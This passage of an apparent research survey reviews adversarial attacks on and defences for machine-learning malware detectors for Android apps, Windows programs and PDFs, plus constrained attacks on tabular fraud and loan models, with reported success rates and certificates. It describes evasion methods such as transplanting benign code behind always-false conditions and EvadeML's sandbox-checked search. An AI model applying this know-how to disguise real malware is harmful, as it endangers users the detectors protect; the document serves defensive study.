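The attack only adds code. For each of the 500 features that most strongly suggest a harmless app, the researchers looked for up to five harmless apps containing it and extracted the relevant code, along with whatever that code needs. They inserted each piece into a nearly empty app to measure its side effects, and discarded pieces that would raise the malware score overall. To disguise a malicious app, the attack selects the pieces that lower the score most until the predicted score is low enough, then inserts them all at once. The added code sits behind a condition that is always false when the app runs, so the malicious behaviour should stay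 the same. Analysis software has difficulty proving that the condition is false, so a step that removes dead code should fail to recognise the addition.

The test set had 5,952 malicious apps. Before any attack, DREBIN caught 5,330 of them, while Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, caught only 4,108. The researchers attacked only the apps that each detector had caught. They tried a low-confidence attack, which stops once the score crosses zero, and a high-confidence attack, which continues until the app scores like a typical harmless one. With both attacks and against both detectors, every app that the tools generated without an error evaded detection. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds.

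Evading Sec-SVM took more feature changes than evading DREBIN, over 50 on average, the researchers reported. But the apps made to evade the two detectors differed little in general statistics that an analyst might check. An attacker who inserts code in blocks can change many features at once. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features, as the original tests of Sec-SVM did, overstates its robustness.

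The 100% figure leaves out apps on which FlowDroid, the program-analysis tool behind the attack, failed. The share of apps that came through without such errors was:

| Detector | Low-confidence attack | High-confidence attack |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 89.5% | 85% |
| Sec-SVM | 80.4% | 73.3% |

If a failed build counts as a failed attack, these percentages are the success rates. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research prototype, which a determined attacker could presumably fix. Someone with many malicious apps can also tolerate losing a quarter of them. But the failures became more common as the task got harder, so the excluded apps are probably not a random sample. Sec-SVM seems to have caused some of the attacker's apps to break, and the 100% figure excludes them.

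### Do the altered apps still work?

The researchers checked the finished apps by installing and starting them on an emulator. They call this a smoke test, which detects serious damage but doesn't check everything an app does. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026), a study of Windows malware, distinguishes three outcomes that such a test can confuse: the altered file has a valid format but fails to run, it runs without its malicious actions, or it keeps its full function.

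In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) repeated the Android attack with a stricter test. They ran each original app and its altered version on a real phone for four minutes, simulating taps the same way for both, and recorded calls to security-related Android functions. An altered app passed if it had no fatal errors, none of the injected calls ran, and every function recorded for the original was also recorded for the altered version.

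The published code built only 4 of 100 apps against DREBIN and none against Sec-SVM, because the always-false conditions were incompatible with the insertion tool. After a first repair, all the apps installed but none ran, because Android rejected some of the supporting code that FlowDroid had added. A second repair fixed this. The researchers also tested a new attack of their own and ADE, a 2020 attack, for which they used altered apps that its developers had released.

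| Attack | Installed | Ran without errors | Kept the recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code transplants, published version | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Code transplants, one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Code transplants, both repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| New attack with small edits | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

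(For the repaired transplants, the paper's text gives 38 instead of 32.) Some of the published version's problems may come from its age, since Scano and colleagues found that its stability depended heavily on the versions of the Android tools they used. The 18 repaired apps that ran but behaved differently are harder to explain, because the transplanted code never runs and so was supposed to leave the app's function unchanged. Scano and colleagues suspect that the added conditions affected execution.

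The stricter test can also fail a sound app. Of the new attack's four failures, two came from apps that broke even when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them without changes, and two from gaps in the recording. A program may also behave differently from one run to the next. *Tarallo* (2025), an attack on detectors that watch Windows programs run, therefore runs each sample several times before and after the change. The altered version must reproduce the behaviour common to the original runs.

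These tests can greatly change reported success rates. In Scano and colleagues' experiment, AdvDroidZero, a 2023 attack that can only query the detector, fooled DREBIN with 84% of apps. After adjusting for altered apps that no longer behaved properly, they put its success rate at 48%. The same adjustment lowered their own attack's rate from 94% to 86%.

### How much of the change is accidental?

Scano and colleagues also measured the side effects of inserting code. The repaired transplant attack was predicted to change an average of 5.0 features against DREBIN and 13.3 against Sec-SVM, but the finished apps had 20.7 and 26.6 changed features. Most of the changes against DREBIN were therefore accidental, and the accidental changes hid much of the difference between the two detectors. These averages come from the low-confidence attack on a sample of 100 apps, which may be why the Sec-SVM figure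 is below the earlier average of more than 50.

The new attack inserts individual items, such as permissions or web addresses, or disguises items already in the app. It needed to change an average of 1.0 feature against DREBIN and 6.2 against Sec-SVM, which matches an idealised attack that edits the feature vector directly. The apps grew by 0.17% on average, compared with 23.87% for the transplants.

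Counting changed features can still be useful, since it shows that Sec-SVM makes a careful attacker change about six times as many features as the unhardened detector does. The count is of little use for assessing an attacker who moves code in large blocks. The hardening also didn't stop the careful attacker, who evaded both detectors every time.

The two teams also disagree about whether an attacker can foresee side effects. Scano and colleagues record them in a table E with a row for each feature and a column for each possible edit. An entry is +1 if the edit adds the feature, −1 if it hides the feature and 0 if it does neither. If t marks the chosen edits, the new features are

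x′ = x + Π(Et),

where Π here stands for a correction that keeps every feature at 0 or 1. The attacker can then follow gradients with respect to the edits themselves. For DREBIN, matching strings was enough to fill in the table. That is a real counterexample to the view that side effects are unpredictable even for DREBIN, but it relies on small edits and simple features. Pierazzi and colleagues were inserting whole blocks of code with everything those blocks depend on.

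Researchers also disagree about the constraints. Scano and colleagues would drop plausibility and robustness to preprocessing as strict requirements. They know of no machine-learning malware detector that performs the proposed cleaning, and software that tries to remove unreachable code can easily make mistakes. On plausibility, they cite Gilmer and colleagues, who found that attackers seldom need to be imperceptible, and add that nobody had tested whether transplanted code looks innocent to analysts. Pierazzi and colleagues have in mind a criminal service that disguises apps in bulk, where obvious obfuscation could arouse suspicion because some antivirus companies flag files just for using it. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of attacker. No analyst will look beforehand at an app that only has to get past an automatic filter, but one may well examine an app that has to stay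 in circulation for months.

### Windows programs and the trouble with positions

Windows programs use the Portable Executable file format, which contains headers, code and data, along with fields and gaps that current versions of Windows ignore. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) describes how attackers use these fields and gaps to insert, remove or replace content without changing what the program does. Some detectors compute features from the file, while others, such as the neural network MalConv, take the raw bytes as input.

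Bytes are numbers from 0 to 255, but an Lp norm doesn't work as well for them as it does for pixels, because the numbers are codes and closeness between them means little. On ordinary PC processors, for example, the byte 116 can start an instruction to jump if two values are equal, and 117 can start an instruction to jump if they are not. Changing a byte by the smallest possible amount can therefore reverse a decision in the program.

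An Lp norm also requires two lists of equal length, because it compares them entry by entry. Even if the longer file is cut to match, an insertion distorts the comparison by shifting every entry after it. ABCDEF and XABCDEF differ in all of the first six positions, although only one letter has been added. The striped image shifted by one pixel has the same problem.

In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) instead use edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into the other. For example, the distance between ABCDEF and XABCDEF is 1. They consider edit distance a reasonable stand-in for the attacker's effort when an attack makes many small edits one after another, because each edit adds work. It is much less suitable when an attacker appends a large block in one go.

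### Certificates by random deletion

RS-Del adapts randomized smoothing, which for images adds noise to the pixels. Adding noise to bytes makes little sense, so the method deletes bytes instead. To classify a file, it goes through these steps:

1. Delete each byte independently with probability p, for example 99.5%, and close up the gaps.
2. Give the remaining bytes to a version of MalConv that the researchers trained on such fragments, and record its answer.
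3. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the most common answer.
4. Make another 4,000 fragments and use them to compute μ, a cautious lower estimate of how often the model gives that answer. With 95% confidence, the true share is at least μ.
5. Convert μ into a radius r, the number of byte edits that cannot change the result. If μ is too low, give no answer.

The last step rests on a simple idea. Suppose an attacker substitutes r bytes. With probability p^r, the random deletion removes all r of them, and the fragment is then one that the original file could equally have produced. The attacker can influence only the other fragments, so the share of votes for the original answer falls by at most 1 − p^r. With two classes and equal thresholds, the answer is safe as long as

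μ − 1 + p^r ≥ 1/2,

which gives

r = log(1.5 − μ) / log p, rounded down.

If p is 0.995 and μ is 0.95, the radius is 119 bytes. The radius can't exceed 138 bytes, even if every fragment gets the same answer. Huang and colleagues use a longer argument for insertions and deletions, based on the longest sequence of bytes that both files contain in the same order. They show that substitutions are the worst case for their bound, so the same radius covers any mixture of the three kinds of edit.

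On a public collection of Windows files called Sleipnir2, the ordinary MalConv model was right on 98.9% of test files. The smoothed versions did as follows:

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

The detector can work with fragments that each keep one byte in 200 because 1,000 fragments together include about 99% of the file's bytes. Huang and colleagues also suggest that some clues, such as file size and the frequency of each byte value, survive deletion well. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, the model classified 91% of the test files correctly with a certified radius of at least 128 bytes. The method did worse on a second collection from VirusTotal, where deleting 99% of the bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

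Malware authors only want malicious files to be classified as harmless, so the method can be tuned to guard against that error. Huang and colleagues required fewer votes for a malicious verdict, which raised the median radius for malicious files from 137 to 578 bytes. The radius for harmless files fell to 10 bytes, and the error rates barely changed.

Most files within these radii wouldn't run, because the set includes every possible edit to every byte. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because if no file within the radius changes the answer, no working program within it does either. Pierazzi and colleagues' necessary condition uses the same reasoning.

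The radius is small, though, compared with what attackers do. Huang and colleagues ran published attacks against the ordinary model and against a smoothed one that deletes 97% of bytes and can certify at most 22. These are the results on Sleipnir2, for attackers with full knowledge where the attack allowed for it:

| What the attack changes | Median edit distance | Success, ordinary model | Success, smoothed model |
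|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields that don't affect function | 17 bytes | 0.6% (queries only) | 0% (queries only) |
| Obsolete part of the header | 58 bytes | 0% (queries only) | 0% (queries only) |
| Position of blocks of code | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Unused space in the file | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% |
| Sections added from harmless files | 2.10 MB | 99.2% (queries only) | 54.1% (queries only) |

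The attacks small enough for a certificate to cover hardly worked on the undefended model. Those that did work made changes more than 100 times larger than the 137-byte radius. Smoothing had mixed effects on these larger attacks, and for two of them, whether it helped or hurt depended on the dataset. On the VirusTotal files, smoothing lowered the success rate of the attack on unused space from 96.0% to 43.9%, but raised that of the attack that adds sections from 76.2% to 100%. Huang and colleagues suggest that very large additions can outweigh the malicious signal.

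Newer certificates change the method or the unit it works on. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) vary the deletion rate with input length. This greatly enlarged the certified sets in four language tasks, but they did not test it on programs. Other researchers split a file into chunks, classify each chunk and take a vote, which protects against an attacker who alters one continuous region but not against one who scatters edits through the file. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) returns to feature vectors, removing groups of features and adding noise to the rest. Such a certificate doesn't depend on file length, but it must account for all the side effects of an edit.

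### Other current defences

If attackers mostly add material, a defender can use a monotonic classifier, in which adding a feature can only make a file look more malicious. Adding code from harmless apps then doesn't help the attacker. Inigo Incer and colleagues tried this on Windows malware in 2018, and Pierazzi and colleagues report that it reduced detection by 13% on average and caused many false alarms. They also note that an attacker might get around it by starting with a harmless app and adding a small piece of malicious code.

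Adversarial training is harder for programs than for images because the defender needs an attack that produces working programs. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) uses a reinforcement-learning agent that learns by trial and error which edits help a Windows file evade detection. The defence problem nests an attack inside the detector's training, as in Madry and colleagues' training objective.

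Malware also changes over time even when nobody is attacking the model, so a detector that resists older disguised files may miss newer malware that isn't disguised. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of Android malware with 379,680 attack evaluations, combines adversarial training with active learning, in which the defender keeps choosing informative new samples to label and train on. The combination kept both the robustness of adversarial training and the performance over time of active learning.

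Evaluations have started to test feature vectors and real apps separately. An Android competition described in *DeepTrust* (2025) has a track for each. In the feature track, a detector must first raise false alarms on no more than 1% of harmless apps. The organisers then measure how much malware it catches when an attacker changes up to 25, 50 or 100 of about 1.46 million features. In the other track, an attacker who doesn't know the model edits the apps themselves, changing at most 100 features. On Windows, *EXE-Bench* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations compared either detectors' performance or their resistance to attack, and it ranks detectors on the trade-offs that matter in use.

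Most of this research tests one model at a time, while commercial products increasingly combine several components. The best evidence here on commercial products comes from Scano and colleagues, who submitted 100 malicious Android apps to VirusTotal before and after their attack, with at most ten queries per app. The average share of antivirus products that flagged an app fell from 27% to 13%. Signing the apps again with a different digital certificate, without changing their code, lowered the share to 22%, so over a third of the drop required no adversarial edit.

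## Malicious PDF files: does norm-based training help?

A malicious PDF usually contains a script or other data that exploits a bug in the program that opens it. The attacker can change almost anything else in the document, as long as the exploit still runs. With PDF detectors, researchers could also check whether training on altered feature vectors protects a detector against altered files, which the Android experiments did not check. Such training is convenient because the defender doesn't have to produce working malware.

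### The object tree

The body of a PDF file is a collection of numbered objects. Many of them are dictionaries, which list named entries whose values can be numbers, text or references to other objects. A reader program starts at a root object and follows the references to everything else. Objects can refer back to each other (a page names its parent, for example), so detectors keep only the shortest route to each object, which leaves a tree. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, give the example of a one-page document that runs a harmless script when someone opens it. Its tree looks roughly like this:

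```
/Root
  /Type
  /Pages
    /Type
    /Kids        (the page, with its size and contents)
    /Count
  /OpenAction
    /S           (kind of action: script)
    /JS          (the script)
```

Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector in 2013 that uses the paths in this tree as yes-or-no features. For example, the feature for /Root/OpenAction/JS is 1 if the file contains that path and 0 otherwise. The number of possible paths is unlimited, so they kept the 6,087 that occurred in at least 1,000 of 658,763 files. Their later version, Hidost, merges paths that mean the same thing. Some papers use the name Hidost for both versions, but here SL2013 refers to the 2013 detector and Hidost only to the later one.

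Other detectors look at content instead of structure. PDFRate, by Charles Smutz and Angelos Stavrou, uses features such as the file's size, the length of the author's name and the number of times certain keywords appear.

### What a norm makes of an edit

In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) analyzed an attack that pastes pages from an ordinary document into a malicious one. In their data, inserting material under the /Pages branch can flip up to 1,195 path features from 0 to 1. The exploit, which is in another branch, still runs.

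With yes-or-no features, each flip has size 1, so this edit measures 1,195 in L0 and √1,195, or about 34.6, in L2. Deleting the /JS entry from the small tree above flips one feature and measures 1 in both norms, but it removes the script. A budget of ten flips would therefore allow this deletion, which disables the malware, but forbid the larger edit that makes the file look like a long report. An L-infinity limit can't separate the two edits either, because a limit below 1 forbids every edit and a limit of 1 allows them all.

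### EvadeML: searching for a disguise

Xu and colleagues built EvadeML, an attack that edits the files themselves. The attacker doesn't need to know how a detector works, but must be able to submit files and see the detector's score. The search starts with 48 randomly altered copies of a malicious PDF. Each alteration deletes an object, inserts one from a harmless PDF or swaps an existing object for a harmless one.

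EvadeML opens every copy in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine running an old version of Adobe's reader, and checks whether it contacts the same internet addresses as the original. It discards copies that don't, favours those scored as least malicious, and alters them again, for up to 20 generations. It also reuses sequences of edits that worked on earlier files.

The researchers started with 10,980 malicious PDFs from Contagio, a public archive. Only 1,414 showed network activity in the sandbox, and 500 of those met the test's other requirements, including being caught by both target detectors. For each detector, EvadeML found versions of all 500 files that evaded detection and still worked. On one desktop computer, it averaged 16 minutes per file against a close copy of PDFRate and 5 minutes against SL2013.

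PDFRate relied partly on habits of malware authors that have nothing to do with the exploit. Malicious PDFs seldom contain fonts, because their authors don't bother to add text. In one file, inserting pages raised the font count from 0 to 70 and, along with other changes, lowered the malware score from 0.998 to 0.43, below the usual threshold of 0.5. A single inserted page let 155 of the 500 files evade detection.

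Earlier researchers often assumed that attackers could only add material, since deleting something might break the malware. Of the 2,859 disguised files that got past SL2013, 761 had only additions, 21 had only deletions and 2,077 had both.

*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes an attack that uses only the detector's verdict, although Xu and colleagues thought that hiding the detector's scores might make their search infeasible. The attack measures progress by how many random edits it takes to change the verdict and how many to break the malware. It also evaded both detectors every time on the same 500 files.

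### Testing norm-based training against real files

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, hardened four detectors against attacks on their feature vectors and then attacked them with EvadeML. Two, SL2013 and Hidost, use the file's structure. The other two use the 135 documented features of PDFRate, either as numbers (PDFRate-R) or as yes-or-no values that show only whether each number is zero (PDFRate-B). All four use a support vector machine as their classifier.

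The simulated attacker starts with a malicious feature vector xM and looks for a vector x that minimises

Q(x) = f(x) + λ × Σ(xi − xMi)².

Here f(x) is the detector's score, which is higher for files that look more malicious. The sum is the squared L2 size of the change, so larger changes are penalized but there is no fixed limit. In most tests λ is 0.005, so flipping a yes-or-no feature improves the objective if it lowers the score by more than 0.005. The search changes one randomly chosen feature at a time until no single change helps, and repeats this from several starting points.

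To harden a detector, the researchers ran this attack on the malicious training files, added the resulting vectors to the training data with the label "malicious" and retrained it. They repeated this until the attack found nothing new or they reached a set number of rounds. For comparison, they also hardened detectors with EvadeML itself, using 40 malicious files. The table gives the percentage of 100 other malicious files for which EvadeML failed to find a disguise.

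| Detector | No hardening | Feature-space training | EvadeML training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure) | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost (structure) | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate-R (content) | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFRate-B (content) | 100% | 100% | not needed |

(SL2013 starts at 16% instead of the 0% that Xu and colleagues found because Tong and colleagues discovered and fixed an error in how EvadeML extracted features.)

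Norm-based training helped the structure-based detectors a good deal, but EvadeML still evaded them on 30 to 38% of files. Training on EvadeML almost closed the gap, so their features can support a more robust detector. Feature-space training worked for content-based detectors, although most of the evidence comes from PDFRate-R. PDFRate-B resisted EvadeML without any hardening, which Tong and colleagues had not expected. One possible reason is that its binary features ignore how far a count rises, so adding 70 fonts has no more effect than adding one.

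Feature-space training also made the detectors worse on ordinary files. Hidost detected noticeably less malware when false alarms were kept below 1%, and PDFRate-R had a similar problem. EvadeML training caused little or no such decline in the structure-based detectors.

### Conserved features

Tong and colleagues traced the failure to the simulated attacker's freedom to change features that a real attacker has to leave alone. They define a conserved feature as one that an attacker can't change by itself without breaking the malicious function. To find these features automatically, they used the sandbox:

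1. Delete each object from a malicious PDF in turn, rebuild the file and run it. If it still behaves maliciously, the corresponding feature isn't conserved.
2. Replace each remaining candidate with an object from a harmless PDF. If the malicious behaviour survives, drop that feature too.
3. Combine the results from many files. Drop a feature, along with any that depend on it, if the number of files in which it proved unnecessary is at least three times the number in which it proved necessary.

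This left 8 features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for PDFRate-B. They include the paths that lead to a script and make it run, but also /Pages, which is common in harmless PDFs too. Conserved features aren't necessarily good signs of malware, so ordinary statistical selection misses many of them. When a standard method picked the 8 most useful features for SL2013, only 3 were conserved. It had to keep 510 features to include all 8 conserved ones.

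The repair adds one condition to the simulated attack:

minimise Q(x), with xi = xMi for every conserved feature i.

After training with this condition, SL2013 resisted EvadeML on 87% of the test files, up from 62%, and Hidost on 100%, up from 70%. PDFRate-B stayed at 100% and regained most of the accuracy that the earlier training had cost it. (PDFRate-R has no such version, because the definition needs yes-or-no features.)

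Suppose a detector gives a lot of weight to the presence of a script. Without the condition, the search turns off the script features, because this lowers the score greatly and adds almost nothing to the norm. It also turns on features that are common in harmless documents. The resulting vector describes a harmless-looking file with no script to run, and the defender trains the detector to call it malicious. This does little to help the detector recognize real disguised malware and probably causes false alarms. If the script features are fixed, the vector must keep them alongside the added harmless features, which is much closer to what EvadeML makes.

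The choice of features can matter. When Tong and colleagues held only the JavaScript-related features fixed, as an expert might, SL2013 reached 100%, which was better than with the full set, but Hidost reached only 53%.

### Does the protection carry over to other attacks?

A defender seldom knows which attack to expect, so Tong and colleagues also tried five other attacks. Two of them, which apply only to the PDFRate detectors, make a malicious PDF resemble chosen harmless ones. The stronger of the two largely evaded the PDFRate-R model trained on EvadeML but not the one trained in feature space.

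The difference was largest with MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose harmless features to add. The models trained with conserved features caught all of its samples, while most of the detectors that had learned to resist EvadeML caught none. MalGAN produces feature vectors instead of files, but Tong and colleagues count it as realizable because an attacker could add the corresponding objects to a PDF.

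A plausible reason for the difference is that EvadeML training trains the detector only on the disguised files that one search finds, starting from 40 files and a small stock of harmless objects. Carlini and colleagues' warning about overfitting to an attack applies to this training. The feature-space search can combine harmless features in any way, including many combinations that no real file would have, so it covers more of what other attackers might do.

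The researchers designed one attack to defeat the conserved features of PDFRate-B. It writes certain names in an equivalent form that the detector's feature extractor did not recognise. A classifier using only the four conserved features caught nothing, but the model trained with those features held fixed still caught 98%. That model classifies files using all 135 features. The conserved ones affect which examples it trains on, so it doesn't have to rely on them when classifying.

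*Reverse mimicry*, an attack by Davide Maiorca and colleagues, was harder to defend against. It inserts a malicious script into a harmless PDF. SL2013 and Hidost have features only for a fixed list of paths, so an attacker can put the script at a path they don't cover. Conserved-feature training still helped Hidost, but Tong and colleagues concluded that structure-based detectors may be inherently hard to make robust.

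### Counting branches instead of features

Other attempts at adversarial training had produced many false positives. Chen and colleagues cite follow-up work by Xu's team in which retraining a PDF detector on attacked files raised its false-positive rate to as high as 85%. When Kathrin Grosse and colleagues retrained an Android detector, its false-positive rate rose to 67%. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that an attacker without a suitable limit can make malware look almost the same as harmless files, so a detector that learns to flag this malware will flag harmless files too.

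They therefore wanted a tight limit that still allows the edits attackers make. Their *subtree distance* is the number of branches directly under the root that differ between two PDFs. Their feature space has 42 such branches. Pasting in any number of pages changes only the /Pages branch, so the distance is 1, even if 1,195 features flip. Changing the metadata branch, which affects at most four features, also counts as 1.

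The /Pages branch alone allows 2^1,195 combinations of features, far too many to test one by one. Chen and colleagues instead proved results about whole branches by tracking ranges of values. Take a simple detector with the score

0.5 + 0.8a − 0.4b − 0.6c,

where a score above zero means malicious. Suppose the file contains the script feature a, but not b or c, which both belong to the /Pages branch. Its score is 1.3. If the attacker may insert anything into that branch, b and c can each be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the score must lie between 0.3 and 1.3. It is always above zero, and no insertion there can disguise the file.

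For a neural network, the same calculation proceeds layer by layer. The computed ranges are somewhat wider than the true ones, so the method may fail to prove that a safe file is safe, but it never certifies an unsafe one. During training, Chen and colleagues add the worst loss within these ranges to the ordinary loss. This worst loss is an upper bound for every change the limit allows, whereas Madry and colleagues' method for images uses the worst change that an attack can find.

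Verified accuracy is the percentage of malicious test files for which the proof succeeds. The models in the table differ in the edits they trained against:

| Model | False positives | Delete in one branch | Insert in one branch | Delete in two branches | Insert in any branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.25% | 0% | 49.82% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, one branch | 0.15% | 98.51% | 0% | 87.47% | 0% |
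| Monotonic classifier, 100 trees | 1.78% | 7.67% | 99.04% | 0% | 99.04% |
| Verified training, one branch | 0.56% | 99.68% | 91.86% | 85.28% | 0% |
| Verified training, one branch and all insertions | 1.89% | 99.03% | 99.00% | 58.58% | 88.99% |

(In their conclusion, Chen and colleagues give 99.68% as the figure for insertion and 85.28% as the one for deletion. Their results table shows that both are for deletion, from one branch and from two, and that the insertion figure is 91.86%.)

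A verified accuracy of 0% means the method couldn't prove any file safe, but an attacker may still fail to disguise some of them. The adversarially trained network had a verified accuracy of 0% for insertions in one branch, yet a gradient attack with the same limit failed on 84.6% of the files.

The model with verified training for one branch gives a much stronger guarantee than the ordinary network, but it raises eight times as many false alarms. A mail service that scanned a million harmless PDFs would get about 5,600 false alarms instead of 700. That rate of about 0.56% is far below 85%, though some services might still find it too high.

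### Attackers who ignore the limit

Real attackers can edit as many branches as they like, so Chen and colleagues also tested attacks outside the guarantee. One attack, which followed the network's gradients and could flip any feature, cut average detection across their neural networks to 0.62%. They then turned a sample of 495 altered vectors back into PDFs. Detection rose to 35.23% because of side effects and other mismatches between the vectors and the files. When they also counted files that no longer worked as malware as failures, the attack had failed on 94.25% of the sample. Most of the apparent evasions had destroyed the exploit, the same flaw that Tong and colleagues found in norm-based training.

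An improved version of EvadeML, which checks every file in the sandbox, was far more effective. It eventually got every test file past both the ordinary network and the model with verified training for one branch. It needed at most 2 edits per file against the ordinary network and up to 43 against the verified model, and the largest number of changed features rose from 133 to 475. When the researchers adapted the attack to spread its edits over more branches, the median number of edits needed against the verified model fell from 11 to 8.

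It is unclear how much these extra edits would hinder a criminal. The search runs unattended and took between three days and two weeks on one desktop computer to beat each of these models. Xu and colleagues also warn that the number of edits is a poor measure of difficulty, because a random search makes many useless ones. One of their sequences had 85 edits but changed only 23 features.

The model trained against insertions in all branches held up better. An attack adapted to it still failed on 44% of files after three weeks. The monotonic classifier has a stronger guarantee against insertions, but an adapted attack needed at most ten feature changes to evade it on every file. The attack moved the exploit to another place in the document where it would still run.

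The guarantee also did not cover reverse mimicry, because it applies only to edits to malicious PDFs and reverse mimicry edits harmless ones. The model with verified training for one branch caught none of the 250 working reverse-mimicry files that Chen and colleagues made, while the model also trained against all insertions caught 50.8%.

### Later tests

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, retested both defences using the models the two teams had released: Tong and colleagues' model with conserved Hidost features, and Chen and colleagues' model trained against all insertions. They also collected about 24,000 harmless and 21,000 malicious PDFs from outside the Contagio archive. The harmless ones included bills, books and interactive forms.

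| Model | False positives, Contagio | False positives, newer files | Detection under gradient attack | Detection under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conserved features | 4.96% | 12.59% | 94% | 71% |
| Verified training | 1.89% | 25.28% | 0% | 81% |

Both models still caught about 97% of the newer malware when it was undisguised, but they flagged far too many harmless documents for most practical uses. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to harmless PDFs having changed faster than malicious ones. The earlier experiments couldn't have revealed the problem because their training and test files came from the same archive. The gradient and genetic attacks altered feature vectors, so the detection rates under these attacks may understate how well the models would detect attacks on real files, as Chen and colleagues' conversion test suggests. Both models caught just over half of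 the reverse mimicry attacks, which do produce real files.

Liu and colleagues propose a detector that represents a PDF as a graph, with objects as nodes and references as links. They trained a language model on PDF objects to summarise each node. Their best version had a false-positive rate of 0.07% on Contagio and 4.77% on the newer files, and it detected every reverse-mimicry sample. However, its language model had been trained on the newer test files, without their labels. A version whose language model had been trained only on Contagio had a false-positive rate of 8.6% on the newer files and detected 42% of the reverse-mimicry samples. The reverse-mimicry attack also wasn't adapted to the new detector.

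Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) return to monotonic detectors in *More Is Never Less* and try to avoid the usual loss of accuracy. Their detector, MalSets, converts each feature into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value at each position across all the features in the file. Adding a feature can raise these values but never lower them, and the last part of the model can only increase the malware score as they rise. MalSets can also process features that never occurred in training, because it reads their names as text. A detector with a fixed list of paths can't do this, and reverse mimicry exploits this limitation to hide a script from SL2013 and Hidost.

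None of the five families of attack that Herzog and colleagues tried on Android apps evaded MalSets, which also matched the best detectors on unaltered apps. They did not test MalSets on PDFs, and they note that PDF attackers also delete content, which the guarantee doesn't cover. About three-quarters of the disguised files that EvadeML produced against SL2013 involved at least one deletion.

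## Loan, fraud and network records: budgets set by rules and costs

Banks and network monitors usually store each loan application, card payment or network connection as a row in a table. Turning the model's numbers back into a record is easier than turning them back into a program, because most columns have an obvious meaning. But many possible rows describe records that couldn't exist.

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) discusses a fraud detector that sees only the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. A criminal starts with a $200 payment from an Android phone. It is unclear whether changing the amount to $201, or the device to an iPhone, would count as imperceptible. Whether the change is imperceptible also may not matter, since the criminal would prefer to get $2,000 past the detector.

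An Lp norm treats all columns of a table alike, even if one holds dollars and another months, so the size of a change depends on the units. Rescaling the columns fixes this but leaves other problems. An applicant can choose a loan's purpose but can't edit a credit bureau's files. A category such as card type has no intermediate values. Models usually store it as several columns, with a 1 for the type that applies and 0 for the rest, so an attack that changes these numbers can easily produce a card that is 0.6 Visa and 0.4 Mastercard. Some columns are also calculated from others by a formula.

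Suppose someone asks to borrow $10,000 at 10% a year. The monthly payment is

payment = amount × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1),

where r is the monthly interest rate (here 0.10/12) and t is the number of months. An attacker who thinks that the model prefers longer loans might change the term from 36 months to 60.

| Record | Term | Monthly payment | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 months | $322.67 | Yes |
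| Only the term changes | 60 months | $322.67 | No |
| The payment changes too | 60 months | $212.47 | Yes |

The lender's software could reject the second record before it reaches the model. Yet under every Lp norm, however the columns are scaled, that record is at least as close to the original as the third, because it changes one column instead of two.

### Keeping a search inside the rules

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, define a *feasible set*. Let Ω be a list of rules, such as "the payment matches the formula" or "the credit score stays as it was". The feasible set XΩ contains every feature vector that satisfies all of them. The attacker starts from a vector x and looks for

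the x′ in XΩ that is closest to x and receives the label the attacker wants.

If the rules cover everything that limits a real record, any vector that satisfies them could occur in practice. A missing rule lets in records that could not occur.

An attacker can take the rules into account by adding a penalty for violations to the attack's objective. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) explains that CAPGD, a version of projected gradient descent for tables, turns each rule into a penalty that the gradient can reduce. For the loan, the penalty could be the gap between the stated payment and the correct one. A penalty discourages violations but doesn't prevent them, so the tester still has to check the finished record.

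Another way is to repair the record after every step. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, use this procedure:

1. Compute a step that makes the model's answer worse, and set it to zero in any column that the attacker can't change.
2. Pull the result back within the norm limit.
3. Repair the dependent columns. For loans, overwrite the payment with the value that the formula gives. For categories, set the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0.

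If a step lowers the loan amount to $9,400 and the payment to $315, the repair replaces $315 with $303.31.

A search can also avoid numerical steps. The toolkit *URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) treats an attack as a walk through a graph in which each move applies one permitted edit. The user lists the edits and the dependencies between columns, and the software enforces them during the search. For example, changing a loan's term to 60 months would be a single move that also updates the payment.

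### Learning the rules from network data

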